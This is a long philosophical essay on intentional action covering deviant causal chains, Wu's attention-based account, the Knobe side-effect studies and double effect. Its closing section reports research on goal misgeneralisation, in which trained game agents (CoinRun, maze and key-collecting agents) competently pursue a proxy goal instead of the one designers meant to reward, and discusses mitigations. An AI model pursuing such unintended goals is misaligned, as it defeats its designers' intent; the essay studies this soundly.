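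*The Book of Constructive Virtues* tells a story in which this decides how a man is recorded. He is sailing to fight in a holy war and buys a bag from a fellow traveller, meaning to resell it at a profit. That night he dreams that two figures from heaven are listing who came to fight and who came for other reasons. They are about to list him as a merchant, but he weeps and protests that he came to fight. They write instead that he set out as a warrior and, on the way, bought a bag to resell at a profit.

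## The climber whose thoughts make him let go

Davidson's climber is holding another man on a rope. His only motive is to be rid of the man, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens and the man falls. His desire and belief cause the movement they give him reason to make, but he does not let go on purpose.

The case is a problem for defining intentional action by its causes. Davidson had argued that a person acts for a reason only if the reason causes what he does. A definition based on this would count an act as intentional if a desire and a belief that make it reasonable also cause it. But the unnerved climber would then be letting go intentionally, just like a climber who decides to drop his companion and opens his hands. Davidson therefore added that the desire and belief must cause the act "in the right way".

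Philosophers call a route that fails this condition a deviant causal chain. Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* discusses two other well-known examples. Daniel Bennett imagined an unpractised gunman who shoots at a man and misses, but startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the man to death. Roderick Chisholm imagined a nephew who means to kill his uncle, drives recklessly, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle.

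The gunman fired a gun on purpose and the nephew drove a car on purpose, but the loosening of the climber's grip was not something he did on purpose under any description. John Bishop calls the climber's case "basic" deviance because the causal chain goes wrong between the mind and the first movement. He calls the other two cases "non-basic" because the chain goes wrong later.

### Trying to specify the right way

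Requiring a proximate intention, meaning an intention to do the thing now, excludes the original case, since the climber never decided to let go. But the problem returns if he does decide to let go now, and the decision unnerves him so much that he loses his grip before he can carry it out. His intention then causes the movement he intended, but he still doesn't let go on purpose.

Myles Brand tried to rule out the climber's nervousness as a link by requiring the intention to cause the start of the bodily process with nothing in between. Keil objects that this excludes many ordinary acts, because there is normally a gap between a mental event and the movement it causes. Bishop doubts that the idea of an "immediate" cause makes more sense than the idea of one point being immediately next to another on a line. If Brand allows some events in the gap, he still has to answer the original question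 of which ones to allow.

Another repair relies on feedback. If the cold-blooded climber's glove sticks to the rope, he can shake it free, and if he changes his mind in time, he can tighten his grip. Fred Adams required this feedback loop to stay intact until the agent's part in the act is over. Bishop similarly proposed checking whether the person would have moved differently if he had intended something different. If the cold-blooded climber had meant to open only his left hand, only that hand would have opened. The unnerved climber's hands would presumably have gone slack whatever he had intended.

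This gives the right answer about the climber, but some acts are over too quickly for feedback to change them. Keil also objects in principle that a causal theory is supposed to explain what it is for someone to control what he does, so it can't use "control" or "the agent's part in the act" in its definition. A defender could answer that feedback needs no agent, since a thermostat has it. But reflexes in the climber's arm also use feedback to regulate his muscles, and they keep working while he trembles. The defender therefore has to say which feedback loops count as the climber's own control, which is hard to do without using the idea of control again.

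Davidson "despair[ed] of spelling out" how attitudes must cause an act for it to be intentional, and he doubted that anyone else could do it. A list of conditions that excluded every deviant chain would amount to a strict law connecting mental states with actions, because an intentional act of a certain type would follow whenever the conditions held. Davidson thought there could be no such laws, partly because we can attribute a belief or a desire to someone only in light of what else he thinks and wants.

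Keil agrees with Davidson and adds that plans are much less detailed than events. Flaubert never tells us whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, so there is no fact about it. Similarly, the climber has no plan about what will make his fingers open. An attack of nerves therefore contradicts nothing in his plan, but neither do the many unplanned details of an ordinary act, so comparing what happened with what he planned won't show which causal chains are deviant.

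Davidson's argument is a good reason to doubt that anyone will produce a complete list, but it doesn't rule out a partial account. Doctors can explain a great deal about what has gone wrong in a failing heart without an exceptionless law of healthy hearts. An account of the climber could be similarly useful, even if someone later invents a case it doesn't cover.

### Two balls and two legs

In *Experts and Deviants*, Wu thinks causal theories fail because they leave out attention. His explanation starts from a problem he believes every agent faces. He introduces it in *Attention as Selection for Action* with the example of a person who sees a football and a basketball and can kick either ball with either leg. That makes four possible acts, and he can do only one at a time. If nothing selects one of the four, he won't kick anything.

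Wu calls this the Many-Many Problem, because many possible inputs could lead to many possible responses. Someone who could work out all four kicks at once would still have to select one, so this problem doesn't come from the brain's limits. The problem remains even with one ball and one way to kick it, as long as doing nothing is also an option.

To kick the football, the person has to use what he sees of it to guide his leg. He needs its position but not its colour. Wu calls this use of one input to shape a response "coupling", and counts it as attending to the ball. Wu points out that psychologists rely on the same idea when they want people to attend to an object. They design a task that nobody can do correctly without using that object.

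Intention biases the selection. Wu compares this to setting the switches on a railway. An intention to kick the football with the left leg makes the sight of the football more likely to lead to a movement of that leg. The intention can be a lasting state that keeps the switches set, so it doesn't have to occur again as a separate event just before the kick.

In work published in 1967, Alfred Yarbus recorded people's eye movements as they looked at a painting of a family and a man who had been away. When he asked them to remember the clothes, their eyes lingered on the figures. When he asked about the objects in the room, they looked at those, and when he asked how long the man had been away, they looked at the faces. The viewers intended to follow the instructions, but they presumably didn't intend the particular path their eyes took.

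Recordings from single cells in the visual system are also consistent with this account. When two objects lie in the area a cell responds to, its activity is roughly a weighted average of its responses to each alone. If the animal has to act on one of them, the cell can respond as if the other weren't there.

### What the climber lacks

On Wu's account, to run his uncle down deliberately, the nephew would have to pick him out and use the uncle's position to steer. He does neither, so his intention contributes to the death without directing his attention to the man he kills.

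The climber's case is harder because his target is his own hand. According to Wu, a person who lets go on purpose selects that hand rather than, say, a foot, and relaxes it using information about its current state. This information comes from proprioception, the sense of the position and movement of one's own body. The unnerved climber's hand relaxes because he is nervous, without his using this information. This also explains why a proximate intention didn't help, since a decision to let go now makes no difference unless it guides the selection.

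Wu thinks the deliberate climber attends to his hand unconsciously, but he expects many readers to doubt this, so he offers a weaker claim. The intention must influence some selection of bodily information, even if this selection is not attention and is carried out by a part of the nervous system. The weaker claim is more plausible, but it means that the unnerved climber may lack only some link between his intention and his hand, not attention. It is also hard to reconcile with Wu's earlier argument that the selection must be the person's own. He argued that if a subsystem did the perceiving that guides someone's hand to a glass, her own perceiving would not be guiding it.

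Wu varies the nephew's case to show that attention can guide a movement without the intention directing it. While the nephew is speeding towards his uncle's house, a man in a brightly coloured fur coat catches his eye. Drivers tend to steer towards whatever they are looking at, so he veers and kills the man, who is his uncle. The coat, not his intention, drew the attention that guided his steering.

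On Wu's account, a person controls what he does if it results from his intention to do it and that intention settles the selection by directing "appropriate" attention-guided coupling. We can test this on Bennett's gunman.

| Case | Does his intention or desire help cause the result? | Does attention to the target guide the movement? | Does his intention direct that attention? | Does he bring about the result on purpose? |
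|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-blooded climber | Yes | Yes, on Wu's view | Yes | Yes |
| Unnerved climber | Yes | No | No | No |
| Nephew who hits an unnoticed pedestrian | Yes | No | No | No |
| Nephew distracted by the coat | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gunman and the wild pigs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The gunman intends to kill his victim, and because of this he looks at the man, aims and fires. The man dies as a result. The condition seems to count this as a controlled killing, but the gunman didn't kill him on purpose. Wu could answer that he set out to explain only basic deviance, but one of his main examples, the nephew's case, is non-basic in Bishop's terms.

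Alfred Mele considers a variation that is awkward for Wu even within basic deviance. The climber decides to let go, the signals reach his muscles, and his fingers begin to open. Feeling them move unnerves him, and his grip gives way. The intention has already selected the correct hand and started the correct movement. Wu would have to say that the coupling was no longer appropriate when the grip gave way. That may be true, but Wu would then be using "appropriate" to cover part of what Davidson covered with "in the right way".

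### Where experts look

Wu also uses his account to explain skill. He describes a study by Land and McLeod, who tracked the eyes of a weak amateur, a strong amateur and a professional cricketer as they faced fast bowling. All three looked at the ball as the bowler released it, then shifted their gaze to where it would bounce, and followed it for 100 to 200 milliseconds after the bounce. The better batsmen shifted their gaze sooner. All three looked away from the ball for most of its flight before the bounce, although coaches tell players to keep their eyes on it.

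In a later study, Mann, Spratford and Abernethy found that elite batsmen could keep following the ball after the bounce. They often turned their heads with the ball, which kept it in the same position relative to the head. Wu suggests that this makes the swing easier to plan because one important measurement stays constant.

The pattern is similar in medicine. In a blog post about his book, Wu describes eye-tracking of people searching a chest X-ray for anything abnormal. Those without medical training looked at conspicuous but harmless features, and those with some training searched more widely. The anomaly immediately drew the expert radiologist's eyes.

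The batsmen all intend to hit the ball and the viewers all intend to find what is wrong, but they differ in how well their eye movements help them do it. They usually don't plan or notice these movements. Three cricketers are a small sample, and a philosopher who rejects Wu's theory of action could accept all of these results. But the results show that where a person looks can depend on what he is trying to do, even in movements he never thinks about, which makes it more believable that intention works partly through attention.

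### Intention as memory for work

Wu's 2023 book *Movements of the Mind* gives a fuller account of the intention present during an act. *Prècis of Movements of the Mind* explains it with a thought experiment about a device that can make a person forget what she is doing while she is doing it. Wu suggests that the device would have to erase her intention. She might carry on for a moment from momentum, but if someone asked why she was doing it, she might be surprised to learn that she was. Something similar happens to people who walk into a room and can't remember what they came for.

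Wu concludes that intention is a kind of practical memory, or "memory for work". He links it to working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind and use it for a current task. George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram introduced the term into psychology in 1960 for the memory that holds a plan while a person carries it out. On Wu's account, the contents of working memory change with the situation, which keeps the intention current as the person acts. A general intention to pick up a cup becomes an intention to pick it up from where it now stands.

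Shepherd describes some of the evidence in *Movements of the Mind*, a review of the book. In an experiment like Moray's, where the ignored stream included the listener's own name, people with high working memory capacity noticed their name much less often than people with low capacity. When the researchers told people to listen for their name as well, the high-capacity group noticed it more often than the low-capacity group. Wu thinks both groups had the same intention, because they had the same instructions, and says that it is more active in people with higher capacity.

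Shepherd is not convinced. He argues that people given the same instructions may form slightly different intentions, or may differ in motivation or skill. He also thinks that psychologists use "working memory" to mean too many things for it to explain what intention is.

The distracted cleric raises another difficulty for Wu's account. Working memory holds only a little at a time, and thinking about a quarrel takes up some of it. Yet the cleric goes on with his psalm, and he would turn back if he noticed that he had skipped one. Either his intention still has room in working memory, or it is stored somewhere else while he thinks about his brother. Wu's account works best for people who are concentrating, but distracted people's intentions are the ones that are hard to explain.

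### Can anyone act without attention?

Wu has argued that action always requires attention. In 2016, Carolyn Dicey Jennings and Bence Nanay offered cases of action that they thought posed no Many-Many Problem, meaning that the agent does not have to select among possibilities. In such cases, she may not need attention to act. Habits are a likely source of such cases, and Jennings has since argued that scientists who study habits deny that habits involve attention.

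Wu replied in *Action always involves attention* (2019) that Jennings and Nanay had misunderstood his idea of a pure reflex. A pure reflex leaves the agent no alternative. If behaviour is not a pure reflex, something else could have happened, even if only that the agent did nothing, so there was something to select. Wu says in *Attention as Selection for Action Defended* that, for habits, the data clearly show only that focused or deliberate attention is absent. A habit may still depend on automatic attention that the person doesn't notice.

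He may be right, but if we call whatever guides a habit "automatic attention", no habit could count against the theory. We would need an independent way to check whether attention is there, such as Bisley and Goldberg's measurement of how faint a ring a monkey could see at a given place.

In *Seeing Circles*, Buehler claims that a different kind of experiment shows selection without attention. When people watch a rapid series of images for two targets, they often miss the second if it comes soon after the first, an effect called the attentional blink. Joo and colleagues used two groups of circles as the second target and asked which group had the larger average size. People could still answer correctly. Buehler concludes that they selected the average size without attending to it. Wu replies that only focused attention was missing, and that the researchers say people judge averages best when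 they spread their attention widely. Wu's reading of this experiment is better, though it again depends on counting more than one thing as attention.

In *Attention as Selection for Action*, a conference paper that borrows Wu's title, Henry asks whether attending is an action or a reflex. If it is an action, it requires attention, as every action does, and that attention must be a further action that requires attention, and so on without end. If it is a reflex, the person doesn't do the selecting, so on Wu's view there is no action. Either way, it seems that nobody could ever act.

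Wu avoids the dilemma by treating attention as part of an action instead of something the person does separately first. When someone kicks a football, his seeing the ball guides his leg, and this guidance is part of the kick, just as the swing of the leg is. Henry accepts that this stops the regress, but objects that people can also attend to something deliberately, for no purpose beyond attending. Wu denies this, saying that a person who attends deliberately is always doing something further, such as following an object with her eyes, memorizing it or sharpening her view of it.

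Henry answers that, on a leading theory of the brain, attention is the sharpened perception itself. Objects compete for the response of visual cells, a person's aims bias the competition, and attention is the outcome, so it can't also guide the sharpening. Wu agrees that intention, not attention, settles the competition, and thinks the remaining question is mostly which state to call "attention". Henry suggests that deliberate attending may be an action that attention doesn't guide. If so, the claim that every action requires attention has a narrow exception, which doesn't affect kicking a ball or letting go of a rope.

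Wu starts from the idea that an intentional act is a choice among several causally possible alternatives. In *Problems for Selection Problems*, Antonia Peacocke (2024) argues against this that some intentional acts are causally necessitated. Suppose a father sees his daughter about to step in front of a lorry and pulls her back. Given what he sees and how much he loves her, perhaps nothing else could have happened, but he still pulls her back on purpose.

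Wu could answer with his railway analogy. Once the switches are set, the train can go only one way, but the other tracks are still there. Likewise, the father could see other things and was capable of other movements, and his love for his daughter determined which he made. This preserves the idea that he selected something, but it relies on a weak sense of "capable", in which a leg that jerks under a doctor's hammer was also capable of other movements. Peacocke argues that Wu hasn't shown that reflexes solve no selection problem. If reflexes do solve one, Wu can't use the contrast with them to prove that every action must solve one.

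She also sees a regress. Forming an intention solves one selection problem, but carrying it out raises others about how to do it, which seem to need solving in turn. Wu's idea of automaticity may stop the regress. A trained violinist who intends to play middle C doesn't need further intentions about the angle of the bow, because practice has settled it. Wu now says that readers can accept a weaker claim, that the actions that interest theorists arise from solving a selection problem.

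That weaker claim still implies that attention is necessary for most of what people do on purpose, since someone who used nothing she saw, felt or remembered could hardly do anything deliberately. But people need not attend to the act itself. Searle's pacing man has to take in the wall in time to turn round, though he is thinking about philosophy.

Attention, even combined with skill, is not enough for acting on purpose. The sight of the juice guided the man at breakfast as he poured it, and the sight of the coat guided the nephew. Wu describes an expert fencer in a toy shop whose niece lunges at her with a plastic sword. The fencer parries before she has formed any intention to play. Her eyes are on the sword, and her hand goes to exactly the right place because of the thousands of parries she once made on purpose.

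## The chairman who foresees harm but does not aim at it

A foreseen side effect is a result that a person expects from an action but pursues neither as an end nor as a means. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people ever bring about such side effects intentionally. Alfred Mele at one time said never, and Michael Bratman said sometimes. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, put the question to 78 people in a Manhattan park.

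Each participant read one of two stories, assigned at random. In the first, the vice-president of a company tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment. The second story is the same, except that the programme helps the environment and the chairman doesn't care about helping it. Participants rated how much blame or praise the chairman deserved, from 0 to 6, and said whether he had harmed or helped the environment intentionally.

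Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman caused it intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he helped intentionally. Knobe got a similar result from 42 people with a story about a lieutenant who sends soldiers up a hill and cares only about taking it. When the order sent the soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he put them there intentionally. When it rescued them from enemy fire, 30% said he rescued them intentionally.

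The vice-president has just drawn the chairman's attention to the harm. The chairman's only motive is profit, and he gains nothing from the harm itself. The same is true of the help, so neither his attention nor his motive can explain why people answer so differently in the two cases.

### Repeating the experiment

Larger studies have found the same difference. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) gave the stories to 7,982 people from many countries and asked them to rate how intentional the side effect was on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 5.34 for harm and 2.17 for help. About 95% of the separate samples showed a statistically significant difference in this direction, and none showed one in the opposite direction.

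Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, surveyed a random sample of 2,295 people living in Germany, whereas earlier researchers had relied on whoever was available. They found that 90.5% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and 7.5% said he helped it intentionally, a wider gap than Knobe had found.

The gap between the harm and help cases varied across groups. It was about 20 percentage points narrower among first-generation immigrants than among people native to Germany, and about 11 points wider among managers than among non-managers. The predicted gap was narrowest for religious, first-generation immigrant men with young children, but even in that group the predicted figures were 71% for harm and 43% for help. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues made many such comparisons without correcting for their number, so they treat these differences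 as suggestions for further research.

*Examining the replicability of the knobe effect* reports a failure to replicate the finding. Rasouli Manesh wrote eight stories about harm and eight about help, and gave each to 26 Iranian university students, but none showed the expected difference. An effect as large as the German one should be visible with 26 people on each side, so the small groups don't explain the result. The statistical tests are harder to interpret, because Rasouli Manesh reports separate results for the harm and help stories, while the claim depends on comparing the two. The new stories may also have differed from Knobe's in ways that matter, so this result limits how far we can generalise from the chairman story but doesn't cast much doubt on the original finding.

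### Double effect

Catholic moralists used the idea of a foreseen side effect long before researchers ran surveys about it. The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, allows people to cause some harms as side effects that they may not cause as ends or means. It usually has four conditions: the act must be permissible in itself, the agent must not intend the harm, the harm must not be the means to the good result, and the good must be important enough to justify the harm.

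In a standard example, one pilot bombs a weapons factory knowing that the blast will kill the children in the school next door. Another bombs the school because the children's deaths will demoralise the enemy. The children die in both cases, but only the second pilot's plan depends on their deaths.

Like the first pilot, the chairman doesn't intend the harm, and the harm isn't how the programme makes money. But he may well fail the fourth condition, since profit is a poor justification for serious damage and he never asks whether it is sufficient. A defender of the doctrine can therefore blame him severely and still deny that he intended the harm.

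Many people seem to draw this distinction, though not very sharply. Klein and colleagues also repeated an experiment about a runaway train that a bystander can divert onto a loop of track to save five people. In one version, a heavy object on the loop stops the train, and a man who happens to be standing in front of it dies. In the other, the man's own body stops the train. Sixty-four percent of participants judged the first diversion permissible, and 53% judged the second permissible.

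Philippa Foot illustrated a well-known difficulty with the doctrine. A large man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, the water inside is rising, and the cavers trapped behind him blow him up with dynamite. They could claim that they intended only to clear the exit and that his death was a side effect. Hardly anyone would accept this, but it is difficult to say why, because their plan would have worked just as well if he had somehow survived being blown apart. Knobe's lieutenant raises a milder form of the problem, since he needs his men on a hill that is under fire. The chairman is an easier case, because making money and damaging the environment are plainly different.

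### Three marks of an intended result

Bratman used the two pilots to work out what it takes to intend a result. He had already argued that an intention is a commitment to a plan. From this he concluded that someone who intends a result reasons about how to achieve it, rules out plans that conflict with it, and directs his efforts toward it while he acts.

The pilot who wants to kill the children has all three. He has to work out how to reach them. He can't also approve a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the school. And if he learns on the way that the children have moved to another building, he will change course. The pilot bombing the factory doesn't have to work out how to reach the children, could welcome the evacuation, and would keep flying towards the factory even if the children moved.

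Profit has the same three marks for the chairman. He may wonder how to finance the programme, he will turn down a second project that would eat up its earnings, and if sales are slow, he will try something else. The harm has none of them:

- He doesn't ask how to damage the environment. If the programme turned out to be clean, he would not look for another way to pollute.
- He can adopt plans that conflict with the harm. If an engineer offered him a free filter that removed all the pollution, he could accept it without giving up anything he had decided to do.
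- He doesn't adjust his efforts to make sure the harm occurs. If the river near the factory stayed clean, he would not count this as a failure.

The harm can enter the chairman's planning even though he isn't planning to cause it. He may hire lawyers because he expects protests, or sell his house by the river, but he would do the same if he learned that a rival company was about to pollute the river. In both cases he is planning around something he believes will happen.

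The help also lacks all three marks, so by Bratman's test the chairman intends neither the harm nor the help. The 82% of Knobe's readers who said that he harmed the environment intentionally could still be right, because for Bratman a person can do something intentionally without intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise counts some foreseen consequences as intentional.

Anscombe's test suggests instead that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally. If someone asks him why he harmed it, he can't say he didn't know he was doing it, because the vice-president had just told him. He can only say that he wanted the money and didn't care about the harm. The man at the pump who was only doing his job gave much the same answer, and Anscombe denied that he poisoned the household intentionally. In the terms of the Model Penal Code, the chairman acted knowingly but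 not purposely. Knobe's readers could answer only yes or no, so they couldn't draw that distinction.

### Why harm and help get different answers

Knobe thinks that moral judgement is part of how people apply the concept of intentional action. Cova, in *Unconsidered intentional actions*, sets out a version of this view that Knobe published in 2010. On this version, an agent's attitude to a result lies on a scale from strong opposition to strong support, with indifference in the middle. People call the result intentional if the agent's attitude is further towards support than some default, which their moral judgements set. They expect a decent person to be somewhat opposed to harming the environment and somewhat in favour of helping it. The chairman is indifferent in both cases, which puts him above the default for harming and below the default for helping, so people say that he harms the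 environment intentionally but doesn't help it intentionally.

The best evidence for this view is that readers' own values affect their answers. Cova reports that Tannenbaum and colleagues found a difference among people who had read about the same chairman. Those who regard the environment as inviolable were more likely than others to say that he harmed it intentionally, and less likely to say that he helped it intentionally.

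The rival explanation is that people's anger at the chairman distorts their judgement. Thomas Nadelhoffer has defended a version of it. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman made the less drastic suggestion that people say "intentionally" to convey blame, because "he didn't do it intentionally" sounds like an excuse. As Knobe noted in his reply, they accepted that people talk this way but doubted that it reveals people's concept of intentional action.

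In Knobe's two experiments combined, agents received an average of 4.8 points of blame for harm but only 1.4 points of praise for help, and people who gave more blame or praise were also more likely to say that the agent acted intentionally (a correlation of 0.53). But we would expect the same correlation if people first decided that the agent acted intentionally and then blamed him for it. The German managers' answers also don't fit the blame explanation well. The managers were more likely than other people to say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but Schmidt-Petri and colleagues found no significant difference in how much they blamed him.

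Guglielmo and Malle (2010), in *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?*, also argue against distortion. In four of their six studies, people's judgements of intention varied systematically with how much the agent seemed to want the result. This suggests a third explanation, that people are reporting something about the chairman's state of mind. The two chairmen use nearly the same words, but the first disregards a reason to stop, while the second has no such reason and just doesn't care about an extra benefit. We learn more about a man's values from "I don't care" when there is something he ought to object to. Cova describes Frank Hindriks's theory as an attempt to develop this idea and so keep the principle that judgements about intentional action concern the agent's frame of mind, not the moral value of what he does.

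Edouard Machery's stories about a man buying a smoothie seem to support this third explanation, because they involve no obvious moral issue. People tend to say that the man intentionally pays an extra dollar when the drink requires it, but that he doesn't intentionally get a free commemorative cup when the drink comes in one. He puts up with the extra dollar, as the chairman puts up with the harm, but he has nothing to put up with in getting a free cup. However, paying is arguably his means of getting the drink and not a side effect, which weakens the comparison.

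The Tannenbaum study is a more serious problem for this explanation. If people were only reporting what the chairman wanted or valued, their own views about the environment should affect their answers only by changing what they think he wanted. People who held the environment inviolable were more likely to say that he desired the harm, but no more or less likely to say that he desired the help. Cova adds that in later studies, moral beliefs affected judgements about intentional action but not judgements about desire or intention.

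Knobe's two groups may have answered differently partly because the wording led them to understand the question differently. *Understanding Side-Effect Intentionality Asymmetries* (2020) reports four experiments that support the idea that people take questions about intentional helping literally but interpret questions about intentional harming in another way. In ordinary speech, "help" already suggests an aim but "harm" does not, since frost can harm a crop.

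Knobe's later view fits most of this evidence because it gives a role to both the chairman's attitude and the reader's morality. Its weakness is that we can often explain a surprising answer by supposing that the default was somewhere else, unless we can measure the default separately. The evidence that blame distorts readers' answers is weaker, though nothing here rules out that blame has some effect.

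### Does it matter how much he thought about it?

Scaife and Webber (2013), in *Intentional Side-Effects of Action*, propose that a side effect counts as intentional only if the agent considered its importance when deciding. They point out that "I don't care" can mean "I have weighed this and it is worth very little" or "I am not even going to think about it". Readers may assume the first meaning when the side effect is harmful, because harm counts against the programme, and the second when it is helpful, because the chairman already has enough reason to go ahead.

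In one of Scaife and Webber's experiments, a change to a factory would raise profits, improve safety and increase pollution, and the chairman said that all he cared about was profit. Only 45% of readers said that he increased pollution intentionally. Scaife and Webber thought the mention of safety had persuaded readers that he really was ignoring every side effect.

Cova repeated this experiment online, with and without the improvement in safety, and also asked readers whether the chairman had taken the pollution into account. He ran similar tests with two other stories. In one, Ann fills in a pond to get rid of mosquitoes, and this will sadden the children who look for frogs there. In the other, taken from Scaife and Webber, a parent agrees to painful medical tests for a daughter. The table shows average answers on a scale from 1 (no) to 7 (yes).

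| Story | Took the side effect into account? | Brought it about intentionally? |
|---|---|---|
| Factory: profit and pollution | 3.56 | 5.20 |
| Factory: profit, safety and pollution | 3.24 | 4.96 |
| Pond: Ann regrets the sadness | 5.59 | 2.77 |
| Pond: Ann doesn't care about it | 3.90 | 4.17 |
| Pond: Ann is glad of it | 5.40 | 4.43 |
| Tests: parent agrees after some thought | 4.90 | 1.97 |
| Tests: parent agrees at once | 3.13 | 2.20 |

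Mentioning safety made no significant difference to either answer about the factory. Readers tended to deny that the chairman had taken the pollution into account, yet they tended to call it intentional. When Ann regretted making the children sad, readers thought she had given it more consideration than when she didn't care, but they rated it less intentional.

Cova also wrote a story about a terrorist who has planted a bomb in a nightclub and then learns that his son is inside. After careful thought, he defuses it, although he knows and regrets that this will save the Americans he wanted to kill. Only 7 of 30 readers said he saved the Americans intentionally. Considering a side effect is evidently not enough to make people call it intentional.

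We can be less sure that consideration makes no difference at all. The parent who agrees at once also says "I don't care about the pain", so Cova changed the parent's attitude along with the amount of thought. If less thought lowers the rating and a callous attitude raises it, the two effects may have cancelled out. The thoughtful parent's ratings were also already so low, with 73% of readers choosing 1, that less thought could hardly have lowered them further. Scaife and Webber had found that 66% of their readers called the same parent's act intentional, and Cova doesn't explain why his readers disagreed so strongly.

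These stories vary in how much the agents weigh the side effect, but all of the agents think of it before they act. A test of attention would need a chairman who hears the warning in January and signs the papers in June while thinking about something else, though he still knows about the harm. People might judge him less harshly, or more harshly for putting the harm out of his mind so easily. By Bratman's three marks, he intends the harm no more and no less than a chairman who worries about the river all night and signs in the morning.

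## A game-playing agent trained to reach a coin

Unlike the chairman, who says he wants profit, an agent trained only to play a video game can't say what it wants, so we have to judge from its behaviour or its inner workings whether it is trying to do anything.

In CoinRun, a simple two-dimensional game, a figure starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and other hazards. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play it using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program to make the moves that led to points more likely. The network received the screen image and chose a move. Only touching the coin earned points; it earned 10 and ended the level. The 100,000 training levels had different layouts, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

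After 200 million steps of training, the agent could cross levels it had never seen. The researchers then put the coin in random places within reach. The agent still usually went to the right-hand end, often passing the coin. It also still got round the obstacles, so it had kept its skill. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which happens when an agent in new conditions competently pursues something other than what its designers meant the training score to reward. If the agent had got stuck or run into an enemy, it would have failed for lack of ability instead.

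An agent that runs to the right picks up many coins because they often lie on its way. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports a rerun in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a program that randomly chose between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The difference may come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. Their own agent missed it less often, so the coin may have had some influence on where the agent went.

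The same failure appeared in other games. An agent controlling a mouse, trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. Another agent had to collect keys to open chests, and earned points only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which were displayed in a corner of the screen.

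### Selecting a policy and selecting an action

Engineers trained the agent to get the coin, but whether it was trying to get the coin depends on how it selected its actions. Training selects a policy, the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation. Points affect only the choice of policy. Once training is over, the policy stays the same whether or not the figure touches another coin. The coin therefore helps explain why the researchers ended up with this policy, but it may have little to do with why the figure is jumping to the right at this moment.

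We can't tell from the training score what the agent learned to pursue. Suppose, for example, that one policy always goes to the coin, another always goes to the right-hand end, and both are equally good at avoiding hazards.

| Level | Points for the coin policy | Points for the right-hand policy |
|---|---|---|
| Training: coin at the right-hand end, few enemies | 10 | 10 |
| Training: coin at the right-hand end, many enemies | 10 | 10 |
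| Test: coin on the ground, halfway along | 10 | 10 |
| Test: coin on a high ledge, halfway along | 10 | 0 |

Both policies score 10 on every training level, and a million more levels of the same kind would not distinguish them. The first test level doesn't distinguish them either, because the policy that moves right runs into the coin by accident, so the difference shows only at the ledge.

Both policies score equally well, so something else must determine which one the network learns. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn whichever goal is easier, for example because it depends on simpler features of the picture. They compare this to evolution, which favours people who leave descendants. People mostly care about things like food and love rather than the number of their descendants, because in the past food and love tended to go with having descendants.

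When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going to the coin. In the invented example, if the right-hand policy missed half of the randomly placed coins, its average score would fall only from 10 to 9.9, but the coin policy would now score higher. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with training coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level. Their agent went to coins anywhere in a level.

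*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a training method that doesn't depend on such levels being common. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best possible score. Ordinary training aims for a high average score, and failing the revealing levels hardly lowers that average if they are one in a million. Minimax training tries to minimise the largest expected regret, so a policy that loses 10 points on the ledge does badly no matter how rare ledges are. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training comes close to the best average score, but not when it comes close to the smallest worst-case regret. In tests on simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods resisted the failure better than ordinary training, although they did not always find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. The method can help only if some of the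 levels available for training separate the two goals.

Even a complete record of an agent's latest training isn't enough to predict what it will pursue. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find one coloured shape in a maze, then trained copies of them to find a different one. The copies often kept preferences from the first stage, even for features that were no longer rewarded. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change what the agent ended up pursuing.

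### Defining intention for a machine

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention without needing to ask the agent anything. They describe an agent by what it believes causes what, how probable it thinks each possibility is, and how much it values each result (the result's utility). By their definition, an agent performs an action intentionally if it had at least one alternative and none had a higher expected utility.

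To intend a result, an agent must intend to affect the outcome, which means, roughly, that it would have had no reason to act as it did if its action made no difference to that outcome. The result must also be the best of those the agent considered possible. A surgeon who removes part of a cancer patient's lung intends to affect whether the patient lives. If the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death, because survival was possible and better.

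Suppose Louis plants a bomb at a table because he wants both people having lunch there dead, and either death would be reason enough. He would still plant it if he learned that one of them would die anyway, so a but-for test applied to each death separately would wrongly imply that he intends neither. The definition instead uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if all were guaranteed to happen anyway, would leave him no reason to act. That set contains both deaths, so he intends both.

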